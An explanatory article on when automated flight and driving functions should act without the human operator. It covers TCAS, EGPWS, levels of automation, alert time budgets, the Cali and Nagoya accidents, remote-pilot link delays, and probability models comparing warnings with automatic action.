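# When automated flight functions may act without the pilot: time-critical and non-time-critical decisions

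## What it means to transfer authority for a flight function

When an airliner descends toward high ground, a warning system sounds the words "pull up", and the pilot must do so. Some fighter aircraft carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which also gives a warning, but if the pilot has not pulled up, the system flies the aircraft away from the ground. Both systems detect the same danger and lead to much the same manoeuvre. They differ in who holds execution authority, which is the right to carry out an action on the aircraft, as distinct from detecting a problem or recommending a response.

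A flight function is any task that a person or machine must perform to keep an aircraft safe and on course, such as avoiding terrain, avoiding other traffic or deciding whether to abandon a takeoff. Transferring authority for a function means moving the right to perform all or part of it from the pilot to a machine, or back. Designers decide much of this before flight. Engineers use the term "trading of authority" when control of a function passes between human and machine during operation, whichever of them starts the change.

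### Four stages, and two airliner systems

In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005), the risk engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate one stage fully and leave the next to the pilot.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) protects against mid-air collisions and works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track each aircraft's range, altitude and bearing. It estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the rate at which that distance is shrinking, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its booklet on the system. For example, two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600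 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS II, the version on larger airliners, gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory, issued 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, helps the pilot look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory, issued 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed limit. Both timings depend on altitude (FAA, 2012). If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange data so that their advisories complement each other. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

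The enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS) guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Earlier systems measured only the height directly below the aircraft, so a warning about a steep slope ahead could come too late. EGPWS combines the aircraft's position, air data and radio altitude with a database of the world's terrain and airports, and computes clearance envelopes ahead of the aircraft. If an envelope runs into terrain in the database, EGPWS gives the crew a caution roughly 40 to 60 seconds before the potential conflict and a warning roughly 20 to 30 seconds before it, according to Inagaki.

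In both systems, the machine does nearly all the acquisition and analysis, since no pilot could interrogate transponders or search a terrain database by hand. At the decision stage, TCAS goes a little further than EGPWS because it chooses between a climb and a descent, whereas the response to terrain is nearly always to climb. The pilot may disregard a resolution advisory when sure that it is wrong. This freedom is narrower than the word "advisory" suggests, because a pilot who does the opposite of a coordinated advisory may fly toward the escape path that the other crew has just received. The pilot carries out the action stage in both systems.

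A manufacturer can transfer only the execution of a manoeuvre to the automation and leave the other stages unchanged. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes how the autopilot can fly the resolution advisory on many of the company's aircraft. The traffic advisory arms a special mode, the resolution advisory engages it, and the autopilot steers to a vertical speed just inside the range that TCAS has marked as safe. TCAS still detects the intruder and selects the manoeuvre, and the crew can return to the manual procedure at any time, so the transfer covers execution authority only. The pilot in command keeps final authority, the right to overrule every other agent, which tradition and law assign to that role. The international airline pilots' federation, IFALPA, asks for a similar choice in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, which would let pilots either couple the function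 to the autopilot or fly its guidance by hand.

### Levels of automation

Engineers often use a ten-level scale to describe how much authority is transferred. Thomas Sheridan published the scale in its familiar form in 1992, and Inagaki and two colleagues later added a level between 6 and 7.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
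| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 6.5 | Announces the action and carries it out at once |
| 7 | Carries out the action, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Carries out the action and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Carries out the action and informs the human only if its own logic calls for that |
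| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the human |

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6, where the machine stops needing the human's approval and instead acts unless the human vetoes it. An unconscious pilot can neither approve nor veto, so a level 5 system would wait until impact, while a level 6 system would act. From level 6.5 upward the human has no say before the action begins, and the levels differ in whether and when the human learns what the machine has done.

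Inagaki justifies level 6.5 as a way to reduce automation surprise, in which a pilot sees the aircraft do something and cannot tell why. Some emergencies leave no time for a veto, but an unexplained manoeuvre may provoke the pilot into fighting it. Announcing the action as it starts causes no delay and partly explains it. By the same reasoning, the veto in level 6 is useful only if the pilot has time to use it. If a design allows two seconds for a veto but the pilot needs five to understand the situation, it is nominally level 6 but works much like level 6.5.

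Ordinary TCAS is at level 4. Inagaki places Auto GCAS at level 4 while the warning sounds and the pilot can still respond, and at level 6 once the pilot has failed to respond and the computer takes over. The Airbus autopilot mode is probably closest to level 6 too, because the crew sees the mode arm at the traffic advisory and can decline it before or after it engages.

The scale's lower levels describe help with a decision and its upper levels describe execution, but it barely covers information gathering, where TCAS and EGPWS are most automatic. A level also does not predict how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with an earlier critic that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so the models' predictions may not match what is observed. The levels are best used to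 describe what a design permits, while trials with pilots are needed to determine whether it works.

### Authority, ability, responsibility and accountability

Authority, ability, responsibility and accountability are often confused in conversation, but they have separate meanings here. Authority is what an agent is permitted to do. Ability is what it can do in the circumstances, given its skill, means and available time. Responsibility is the duty, held beforehand, to bring about a good result, and accountability is having to answer for the result afterwards. A machine can have authority and ability, but it cannot be accountable; the people and organisations that built, approved and operate it are.

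Authority, ability and responsibility may not all rest with the same party in a single encounter. A pilot who has fainted keeps full authority over the aircraft but cannot use it, while a TCAS unit without an autopilot link works out the right manoeuvre but has no authority to fly it. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to a resolution advisory takes on responsibility for keeping the two aircraft apart. The guidance thus leaves the pilot free to decline the advisory.

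In a sound design, no agent has more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The second rule is easier to break than designers might expect. An essay in FlightGlobal describes pilots who have delegated "functional authority" to automation but still feel that they hold executive responsibility, and who trust that they can take the function back on demand, though sometimes they cannot. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that it may be unwise to blame a person who had too little time to decide and act merely because the design gave that person full authority.

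### The claim that the human must have the last word

Most thinking about cockpits starts from human-centred automation. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) offered NASA a concept and guidelines for this approach. The approach's best-known principle is that the human must remain the final authority over the automation.

The main reason for keeping authority with the pilot is that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen to an aircraft. Somebody on board has to deal with the events they missed, and in this sense operators complete the design, an idea Inagaki takes from earlier writers. It would also be unfair to hold captains responsible for a flight without giving them command of it. Accidents are another reason. Near Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R unintentionally selected a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing, and then tried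 to land without following the procedure for cancelling that mode. The autopilot treated the pilot's forward push as a disturbance and moved the stabiliser to counter it. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft finally stalled and crashed. The pilot and the autopilot each had enough authority to oppose the other, and the autopilot had no information about what the pilot now intended.

The 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, is a contrasting case. A Boeing 757 crew had lost track of their position and were descending among mountains with the speed brakes extended, which are panels on the wing that help an aircraft lose height. When the ground proximity warning sounded, the pilot pulled up hard and applied maximum thrust, but nobody retracted the speed brakes, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatically retracting them at maximum thrust could have prevented the accident,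 since it is almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust with the speed brakes extended. The argument is persuasive partly because the automatic action would have served what the pilot was plainly trying to do. This would have taken much less authority from the pilot than overriding one whose intention is in doubt.

In human-initiated trading, the pilot hands a function over or takes it back. In machine-initiated trading, the computer takes the function based on its own assessment, and the human is not in command for that period. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that this conflicts with human-centred automation as usually stated. They consider machine-initiated trading for situations where the human has not taken a required action or is taking a forbidden one. In either case, the machine could just warn the human (support by warning) or carry out the protective action itself (support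 by action). Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine-initiated trading may be indispensable even within a human-centred approach when safety is a major factor. However, they base this conclusion on probability models of car driving, and Inagaki warns that private drivers lack the training of airline pilots. The argument shows that the principle of final human authority depends on context, but it doesn't establish which cockpit functions are exceptions.

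Inagaki proposes, as a partial reconciliation, that a machine may act without a directive if the operator approved such life-saving actions beforehand. On this view the human still decides, but earlier. A pilot who consents on the ground has plenty of time to think but does not know what the particular emergency will be, and a human was kept in command because that cannot be known in advance. Prior consent therefore works best for dangers that a designer can define narrowly and a sensor can recognise reliably.

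### Fixed and changing allocations

Traditional design allocates functions statically, so the agent given a function keeps it at all times. The designer may give each function to whichever agent performs it better, automate everything that can be automated and leave the rest to people, or pick the cheapest arrangement. The weakness of static allocation, as Inagaki points out, is that the agent that is better on average may not be better at a given moment. People tire, and under time pressure they do badly at some tasks they otherwise do well.

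Adaptive allocation determines when a function shifts between human and machine, as well as who performs it. This requires a rule for starting the shift, and Inagaki distinguishes two kinds. A critical-event rule shifts the function when a defined event occurs, as Auto GCAS does when a collision with the ground is imminent and the pilot has not responded. A measurement-based rule shifts it according to moment-to-moment measurements of the operator's workload or the whole system's performance, which requires algorithms fitted to the individual. Inagaki notes that some choices of automation level under measurement-based rules can cause automation surprises. Critical-event rules are simpler to implement if engineers can define and detect the event.

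Inagaki's clearest example is the takeoff. Each takeoff has a decision speed, V1, by which the pilot must have begun braking if the aircraft is to stop on the runway. If an engine fails below V1, the rule is to stop; once the aircraft has reached V1, the rule is to continue. Inagaki concludes from a mathematical analysis that neither the pilot nor the computer should have authority over this decision throughout the takeoff. Far below V1, the pilot should have it. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the right choice depends on the situation. The function, the pilot and the fault can be the same in all three cases, with only the aircraft's speed and the time left to act differing.

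### What makes a situation time-critical

The takeoff example shows why a function cannot be permanently labeled "time-critical". A situation is time-critical when the time left for an effective action is close to, or shorter than, the time a human needs to understand, decide and act. Whether the label applies depends on both the situation and the agent, and can change when either does.

Regulators use "time-critical" more loosely. The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), an advisory circular on cockpit alerts, defines a time-critical warning as the most urgent level of warning for the immediate safe operation of the aircraft. Its examples include terrain warnings, windshear warnings and resolution advisories. This classification ranks alerts by urgency so that the crew notices the right one first, but it doesn't establish whether the crew has enough time to respond. A resolution advisory comes 15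 to 35 seconds before closest approach, and Inagaki puts the expected pilot response time at five seconds, so a pilot who follows the advisory promptly will usually have time to spare. The same advisory can become time-critical in the stricter sense if the pilot spends those seconds searching the sky for the other aircraft.

Transferring a response from the crew to the autopilot also changes how long it takes. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) found in a 2011 trial at Toulouse that responding automatically to resolution advisories cut the delay to no more than four seconds. This is a small gain over the nominal five seconds, but it matters more when a crew would have responded late, and most when the crew would not have responded at all.

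## Measuring the time available against the time a pilot needs

To tell whether a situation is time-critical, a designer must estimate how much time remains before the last effective action, which is the latest moment a manoeuvre can begin and still give the required clearance. The designer must also estimate how long each agent needs to reach that point. Comparing the two durations gives the time budget.

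### Working back from the collision

The calculation starts at the predicted collision and runs backwards. The designer first subtracts the time that the manoeuvre itself takes, because an aircraft that starts to climb one second before impact gains almost no height. Everything else has to fit into what remains. Sensors must detect the danger, the system must sound an alert, the pilot must understand it, decide and move the controls, and the aircraft must begin to respond. In symbols:

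margin = time to collision − manoeuvre time − (sensing + alerting + understanding + deciding + moving the controls + aircraft response)

If the time available minus the time needed is negative, the response comes too late, however skilled the pilot is. An automatic function eliminates the pilot's delays or replaces them with much shorter ones, but sensing and the aircraft's response still take time. Automation therefore cannot recover time lost to late detection. Published alert times are measured from the alert onward, so they already exclude the time taken by sensing.

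Suppose a resolution advisory comes 25 seconds before closest approach, when both aircraft are level at the same altitude. The other aircraft stays level, and the pilot climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second. Ignoring acceleration, a pilot who starts after 5 seconds climbs for 20 seconds and gains 500 feet, while one who starts after 15 seconds climbs for 10 seconds and gains 250 feet.

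Whether 250 feet is enough depends on the clearance required. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, where TCAS uses the 25-second setting, its target is 350 feet of vertical separation, according to the FAA booklet. Climbing 350 feet at a steady 1,500 feet a minute takes 14 seconds, so the pilot has at most 11 seconds before starting the climb. The 15-second delay leaves the separation 100 feet short of the target, although the aircraft would still pass clear of each other if their altitude data were right. The aircraft also needs time to reach its climb rate. The booklet assumes that the pilot pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, so reaching 1,500 feet a minute takes about three seconds, and the aircraft gains roughly 40 feet less than it would in a steady climb. This reduces the longest acceptable delay to about nine and a half seconds.

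The table repeats the simpler calculation, which leaves out acceleration, for the other altitude bands. The advisory times and separation targets come from the FAA, and the last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Own altitude (feet) | Advisory before closest approach | Separation target | Climb time needed | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 15 s | 300 ft | 12 s | 3 s |
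| 2,350–5,000 | 20 s | 300 ft | 12 s | 8 s |
| 5,000–10,000 | 25 s | 350 ft | 14 s | 11 s |
| 10,000–20,000 | 30 s | 400 ft | 16 s | 14 s |
| 20,000–42,000 | 35 s | 600 ft | 24 s | 11 s |

In the lowest band, a pilot who takes the expected five seconds gains 250 feet rather than 300. This is a severe case, since most pairs of aircraft start with some vertical separation, and a second aircraft with TCAS would move the opposite way. Still, how late a pilot can respond varies far more with altitude than a single expected response time suggests.

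Designers could give pilots more time by alerting earlier, but this would cause more unnecessary alerts, because a longer time threshold enlarges the protected airspace around the aircraft and more harmless traffic enters it. The FAA describes the TCAS settings as a trade-off between more time and fewer unnecessary alerts.

The time to closest approach is an estimate. Dividing distance by closing speed works poorly when two aircraft converge slowly, because they can drift very close while the computed time stays long. TCAS therefore also uses a fixed distance, between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles, within which it can issue a resolution advisory even if the computed time is long. An intruder that turns or changes its rate of climb can also make the actual time longer or shorter than a nominal 25 seconds.

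### Published budgets

| Alert | Time before the hazard | Expected pilot response |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS traffic advisory | 20–48 s to closest approach | Look for the traffic; no manoeuvre |
| TCAS resolution advisory | 15–35 s to closest approach | Begin within 5 s; within 2.5 s if a further advisory follows |
| EGPWS terrain caution | 40–60 s to terrain conflict | No time stated |
| EGPWS terrain warning | 20–30 s to terrain conflict | No time stated |
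| Car collision warning | A few seconds | No time stated |

Inagaki compares the TCAS resolution advisory, the terrain warning and the car warning to show how much time-criticality differs between kinds of transport. The driver has almost no time to understand the situation and decide what to do. The terrain warning appears to give a pilot more time than the lower TCAS settings do, and a pilot who took five seconds to respond to it would have 15 to 25 seconds left to climb. However, the times for the two aircraft warnings are not directly comparable, because TCAS is designed to achieve a few hundred feet of separation, whereas the height a pilot must gain over terrain depends on the mountain and on the aircraft's weight, speed and configuration.

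### How long pilots take

The five-second figure for TCAS is a design assumption. When TCAS compares a climb with a descent, it projects the aircraft's path as if the pilot began the manoeuvre within five seconds. For later advisories in the same encounter, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds, a stronger pull and a vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute. Real pilots may respond more slowly than TCAS assumes.

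Pilots who must spot the other aircraft themselves need much longer. The FAA's *AC 90-48D CHG 1*, an advisory circular on avoiding collisions by eye, puts the average person's reaction time at 12.5 seconds. It allows 0.1 seconds to see an object and 1.0 to recognise it as an aircraft. *Training Tip*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), notes that becoming aware of the collision course takes another five seconds. The other three of the six steps take 6.4 seconds in total. General Aviation News' *Rash of mid-air collisions leads FAA to update see and avoid AC* (2022) reports the same 12.5 seconds and adds that the eyes need one to two seconds to refocus from a dark instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away. The circular attributes its total to "research" on "the average person", which is weak evidence for a design value.

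With a resolution advisory, the pilot does not have to see the other aircraft, recognise it and judge that it is on a collision course. Those steps account for 6.1 of the circular's 12.5 seconds, and the remaining 6.4 seconds is not far from the 5 seconds TCAS assumes. If the circular's breakdown is roughly right, an alert saves time mainly because the pilot does not have to recognise the threat unaided.

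Surprise should lengthen all these times, but none of the figures shows its effect separately. The TCAS assumption of five seconds normally applies to a crew with some notice, because the traffic advisory threshold comes 10 to 15 seconds before the resolution advisory threshold. FAA slides from a 2024 meeting describe the traffic advisory as preparing the crew for what may follow. An intruder that manoeuvres suddenly can remove that notice. To measure the effect of surprise, researchers would have to give pilots the same alert in a simulator, with and without prior warning, and time them to the end of the response. Without such results for the cockpit in question, a designer should treat five seconds as the response time of a prepared crew, and should distrust a time budget that works only if the pilot responds that quickly.

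### Cali: a prompt response that was incomplete

Flight recorders show how quickly individual pilots responded in real emergencies. At Cali in 1995, the recorded response came well within five seconds, but the aircraft still hit a mountain.

The crew approaching Cali had accepted a more direct approach and were short of time. One of them entered "R" in the flight management computer, which stores and steers the route, expecting it to select a beacon named Rozo near the airport. The computer's database used "R" for Romeo, a beacon about 132 miles from Cali. The aircraft turned east toward the mountains and kept descending. Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report*, completed in 1996 as the Colombian investigation of the crash, blames time pressure that the crew had largely put on themselves. It also finds that, for more than a minute just before the crash, nobody monitored the flight path.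 The first ground proximity warning came about three and a half minutes after the turn began. For most of that time, the crew could have abandoned the approach if they had recognised that they were lost.

The warning then left the pilots 12 seconds. Recorder data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the FAA, show thrust and pitch both rising within two seconds of the first alert. The recorder sampled the commanded thrust only every four seconds, but the sample taken two seconds after the alert was already close to the maximum. The engines were still accelerating toward that command when the recording ended. The aircraft climbed 436 feet from its lowest point and struck trees on a ridge summit.

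The speed brakes stayed out throughout the escape. The NTSB's initial performance study found that retracting them one second into the escape would have carried the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact, "possibly clearing the mountain". Retracting them immediately and holding a steady pitch at the edge of the stall warning could have carried it 300 feet above that point. The first officer instead let the pitch fall and rise again around the point where the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column near the stall, activated.

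According to Aeronautica Civil, the crew had few cues that the speed brakes were extended, and the airline's escape procedure, which the first officer followed correctly, did not include retracting them. With the flaps at less than 25 degrees, the 757's speed-brake caution worked only between 15 and 800 feet above the ground. Aeronautica Civil nevertheless concluded that the crew should have noticed. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own account of stress, which cites research showing that people under stress narrow their attention to a few central things. The investigators used this finding to explain why the captain repeatedly tried to locate a beacon through the computer, but it would explain the forgotten speed brakes equally well.

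The time budget should therefore include the time the pilot needs to complete every action the escape requires. The Cali crew would have scored excellently in a simulator trial that timed only the first pull on the control column. A designer should list the actions, find out which ones pilots omit under pressure, and either allow time for those or have the aircraft perform them.

Inagaki argues for automatic speed-brake retraction because the pilot's intention is obvious, but Boeing's engineers warned that stowing the speed brakes as thrust increased would pitch the 757's nose down. The pilot would probably pull back to correct it, and the rising thrust could then carry the nose too high. The NTSB found 37 types of large jet without automatic stowing at full forward thrust and at least eight with it. It asked the FAA to evaluate the feature for existing aircraft and to require it on newly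 certified types. Designers of new types could compensate for the pitching, so Boeing's objection applies more to retrofitting existing aircraft than to automatic stowing in general.

### When the pilot is on the ground

The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft controls it through a command link, which adds a delay. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) uses a round-trip delay of between 0.2 and 10 seconds. In the worked example, if a remote pilot takes the expected five seconds to respond and the link adds ten, the aircraft starts to climb after 15 seconds and gains 250 feet instead of 500. The delay also affects the quality of the decision, because the pilot sees where the aircraft were earlier and the command takes more time to arrive. If the link fails, the pilot cannot act in time, however quickly they respond.

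In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* (2022), Sakakeeny, Idris and other NASA researchers and contractors divide each function into four steps that closely match Inagaki's stages. For each step, they ask which of five agents should have the primary role: the air traffic controller, the controller's automation, the remote pilot, the automation in the pilot's ground station, or the aircraft. Their worked example is separation assurance, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The table shows which agent has primary authority to assess the conflict and plan the solution. The aircraft always has the primary role in carrying out the manoeuvre, since only it can move.

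| Situation | Conflict far off | Conflict nearer | Conflict imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per aircraft, link working | Controller | Remote pilot | Aircraft |
| Several aircraft per pilot, link working | Remote pilot | Ground-station automation | Aircraft |
| Link lost | Aircraft | Aircraft | Aircraft |

Along the top row, authority moves toward the aircraft as the conflict gets closer. First the controller no longer has time to assess the conflict and instruct the remote pilot, and then the remote pilot no longer has time to react.

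This shift starts earlier when one pilot handles several aircraft, because the workload increases the time the pilot needs without changing the time available. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a pilot with one aircraft just departing from a busy airport, another cruising, a third taxiing and a fourth joining the traffic at an airfield without a control tower. Each might use a different kind of link. A controller cannot rely on a quick answer from such a pilot, so the pilot takes responsibility for separation while the conflict is still distant, with help from automation. As the conflict gets closer, the ground station takes over because the pilot is too busy to resolve it.

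When the link is lost, the aircraft needs authority to act without the pilot at any distance from a conflict. The controller can still move other traffic out of its way, and the remote pilot can tell others what the aircraft is likely to do, but they can help less as the conflict gets closer. The minimum automation on board must therefore be able to keep the aircraft separated from other traffic on its own, even if designers expect it to do so rarely.

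The framework sets out an order of allocation but does not give the boundaries in seconds. Sakakeeny and colleagues leave open when reliance on the remote pilot stops being safe, how long that pilot can usefully supervise, and whether the pilot should remain responsible once the aircraft has authority. They also assume, pending further research, that the controller's automation will not need to separate traffic without a human. A designer can use the framework to identify where authority has to change, but must get the times from measurements.

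Tabassum and Bai tried to calculate one such boundary, the time an aircraft can safely wait for a delayed command before its onboard avoidance system acts. They described each encounter by the other aircraft's relative position in three dimensions, its speed and heading, and the relative vertical speed. At each one-second step, the aircraft could wait or take evasive action. Evasion scored zero, and waiting scored:

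1 − min(1,220 / *d*, 122 / *h*)

*d* is the horizontal distance by which the aircraft are due to miss each other, and *h* is their vertical separation, both in metres. Waiting scores below zero only if *d* is under 1,220 and *h* is under 122, so a large separation in either direction favours waiting. The calculation also allows for random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and discounts future scores. For each situation, Tabassum and Bai averaged the time along the paths that led to a loss of "well clear", the standard safe distance, weighting each path by its probability. On the resulting map, waits ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, mostly between 5 and 10, and were shorter for head-on encounters than for overtaking ones.

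In flight, the allocation program reserves control for the pilot if the map allows at least four seconds and no loss of well clear is predicted within a set period. Otherwise, the onboard system takes over. When a late command arrives, the program checks whether it is still safe. If not, the program looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, then for one in the same plane, and finally accepts any safe manoeuvre.

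Tabassum and Bai simulated 10,000 encounters of 240 seconds each, under several combinations of delay and waiting rule. The pilot was a software model built from earlier experiments, so the results are not direct evidence of how people would behave. With varying delays averaging about five seconds, the map cut the number of times the onboard system took over because it had received no command, from 87,153 to 10,278. Across the set-ups, the aircraft received 15.81 per cent more pilot commands on average. No encounter produced a near mid-air collision.

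Much of this gain arises because Tabassum and Bai chose a baseline system that did not wait at all. Almost any waiting rule would have kept the pilot in control more often. A fixed wait of five seconds, matched to a known five-second delay, did as well as the map on both counts. Overrides of available pilot commands fell from 7,564 to zero, partly because the program now replaced unsafe commands with manoeuvres that resembled them. It did this for about 7 per cent of the commands received under varying delays. On average, 84 per cent of the replacements kept the plane and direction of the pilot's command.

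With varying delays, the map produced the fewest encounters with a loss of well clear, but the calculated probability of such a loss rose from 2.36 to 2.81 in ten million per flight hour. Tabassum and Bai note that both values fall in the FAA's "remote" category. That category means little here, because they divided the share of sampled moments spent too close by the total hours simulated, so a longer simulation of the same encounters would have lowered the probability. The values can still be used to compare set-ups, and together with the count of encounters they suggest that losses were fewer but lasted longer. None was severe by the study's measure.

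Average horizontal deviation from the planned route also hardly changed, at 1,693 metres without waiting and 1,689 metres with it. The simulation shows that an aircraft can often wait for a remote pilot with only a small increase in the time it spends too close to other traffic. It is much weaker evidence that the pilot's command, once it arrives, produces a better escape than the onboard system would have flown.

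## Deciding whether the pilot or the system should act

When the pilot cannot respond in the time available, the system should act. Often, though, the pilot would probably respond in time and the system would probably act correctly, but neither is certain. The designer then has to compare the reliability of the two, and some engineers argue that in such cases the pilot's participation can make the outcome worse.

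Involving the pilot can reduce or increase the share of dangers avoided, depending on how the pilot participates. Suppose a machine acting alone would detect and avoid 98 per cent of dangers. If the manoeuvre also needs the pilot's response, and the pilot responds to 75 per cent of the machine's warnings, together they avoid 73.5 per cent of dangers. If either can start the manoeuvre alone, and the pilot notices half of the dangers the machine misses, together they avoid 99 per cent. The argument against involving the pilot therefore applies to designs in which the manoeuvre needs the pilot's response or the pilot can stop the machine, but it is not a reason to prevent a pilot from acting first.

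Inagaki argues in general terms that final authority should be able to move between human and automation when safety is at stake. He cites mathematical results in which automation at level 6 or higher may be necessary to keep a technical process safe. At level 6, the machine acts unless the human vetoes it.

### When the human has failed to act

Inagaki and Sheridan compare support by warning with support by action in two driving situations. In the simpler one, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver has not yet braked. The computer judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking and gives support only if it detects no braking. It can be wrong at either step.

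In their notation, U and S mean that the situation really is unsafe or safe, while A and NA mean that the driver really is or is not taking the required action. Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer judges an unsafe situation to be unsafe. Let *r* be the probability that the driver heeds a warning and acts on it in time. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the probabilities of avoiding the accident are:

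Warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × *r*

Automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Since *r* cannot exceed one, automatic braking never prevents fewer accidents than a warning does. The value of *r* depends on whether the driver hears the warning, believes it, understands it and brakes hard enough. The time budget enters the model through *r*, which falls toward zero as the time left shrinks below the time the driver needs.

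The model also includes unnecessary support. If the driver is already braking and the computer fails to detect it, either kind of support follows with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). The consequences are mild. A redundant warning may confuse or annoy the driver, and redundant braking may feel a little stronger than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this error to be rare, because a car's electronics already detect whether the driver is braking.

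False support in a safe situation matters more. Its probability, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), is again the same for both designs, but a false warning mainly reduces the driver's trust, while false emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision.

The computer could make fewer false judgements by waiting to collect more information. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting hurts the warning design because it leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking does not need that time, so a designer determined to avoid false activations has a reason to choose it over a warning. The computer still cannot wait past the last moment when braking would be effective, because the formula for automatic braking assumes that braking always prevents the accident once the computer has judged correctly.

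### When the human is doing the wrong thing

In the second situation, the driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle approaching from behind. The computer now works in the opposite order, monitoring the driver for signs of an intended lane change, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and checking the traffic only after it detects one.

Support by action can take two forms here, soft protection and hard protection. Itoh and Inagaki (2012) built both into a driving simulator for the case of a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. Soft protection made the steering wheel heavier, and hard protection cancelled the driver's steering input. In the table, *d* is the probability that the computer detects both the lane change and the danger, P("A"|A) × P("U"|U).

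| Support | Probability of avoiding the accident | Effect if the lane change was in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *d* × chance that the driver gives up on hearing the warning | Annoyance |
| Soft protection | *d* × chance that the driver gives up on feeling the resistance | The driver must steer harder |
| Hard protection | *d* | The driver cannot make the lane change |

Hard protection prevents the most accidents for the same reason automatic braking does. All three designs intervene wrongly with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but hard protection takes the most control from the driver when that happens. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that engineers can easily make P("U"|S) small. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold will suit drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk.

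The computer may also wrongly conclude that the driver means to change lanes. This error is more likely here than in the braking case, because the computer has to infer an intention instead of reading the position of a pedal. A mistaken warning would annoy the driver, but mistaken protection might go unnoticed, since the driver feels the resistance only when turning the wheel. This advantage exists only if the system does not announce its action. Inagaki's own level 6.5 requires an announcement so that nobody is surprised, so a designer cannot both prevent surprise and let mistaken protection go unnoticed.

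Both situations have counterparts in flight. A pilot might omit a necessary action, such as pulling up after a terrain warning, or take a wrong one, such as descending when instructed to climb. The same formulas would apply in a cockpit, but with different probabilities.

### What drivers would accept

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007), in *Support by Warning or by Action*, compared an auditory warning, an automatic safety action and no support in a medium-fidelity, moving-base driving simulator. Both the warning and the automatic action helped prevent accidents. Participants accepted automatic action as long as it could not produce an automation surprise, and their acceptance varied with the situation.

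Inagaki and Sheridan draw on this experiment and a second one, published in 2008, to describe that variation. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, although it prevented accidents better than a warning, which failed when drivers disregarded it. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest soft protection as a remedy because the driver can override it by steering harder.

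The computer in these experiments never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so the drivers' reluctance cannot have come from experience of false interventions. Drivers would presumably be even less willing to accept a real system that sometimes blocked a safe lane change. Acceptance also affects safety, because an irritated operator may switch off a protective function.

For aircraft, the finding suggests, but does not establish, that pilots would accept automatic retraction of forgotten speed brakes more easily than a system that refused their control inputs. Even well-trained pilots experience automation surprises, but these may be more frequent and widespread among ordinary drivers, who often do not understand the systems in their cars (Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*).

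### Adding the cost of errors

The comparison so far shows which design prevents more accidents, but not which is better overall, because it does not count the harm from false braking. The following extension includes that harm, using figures invented for illustration.

Consider only moments when the driver is taking no action, and let *p* be the share of them that are unsafe. *C* is the cost of a crash, and *c* is the extra cost of a false automatic action compared with a false warning. Automatic action is the better choice when:

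*p* × P("U"|U) × (1 − *r*) × *C* > (1 − *p*) × P("U"|S) × *c*

The left side is the cost of the crashes that action prevents but a warning does not, and the right side is the added cost of false actions. The probability that the computer correctly detects that the driver is doing nothing appears on both sides, so it cancels out.

Suppose one moment in 100,000 is unsafe, so that *p* is 0.00001. The computer detects 98 per cent of unsafe moments and wrongly flags one safe moment in 10,000 as unsafe. In a million moments, it detects 9.8 unsafe ones on average and raises about 100 false alarms. Even this fairly accurate computer raises about ten false alarms for every correct one, because unsafe moments are so rare.

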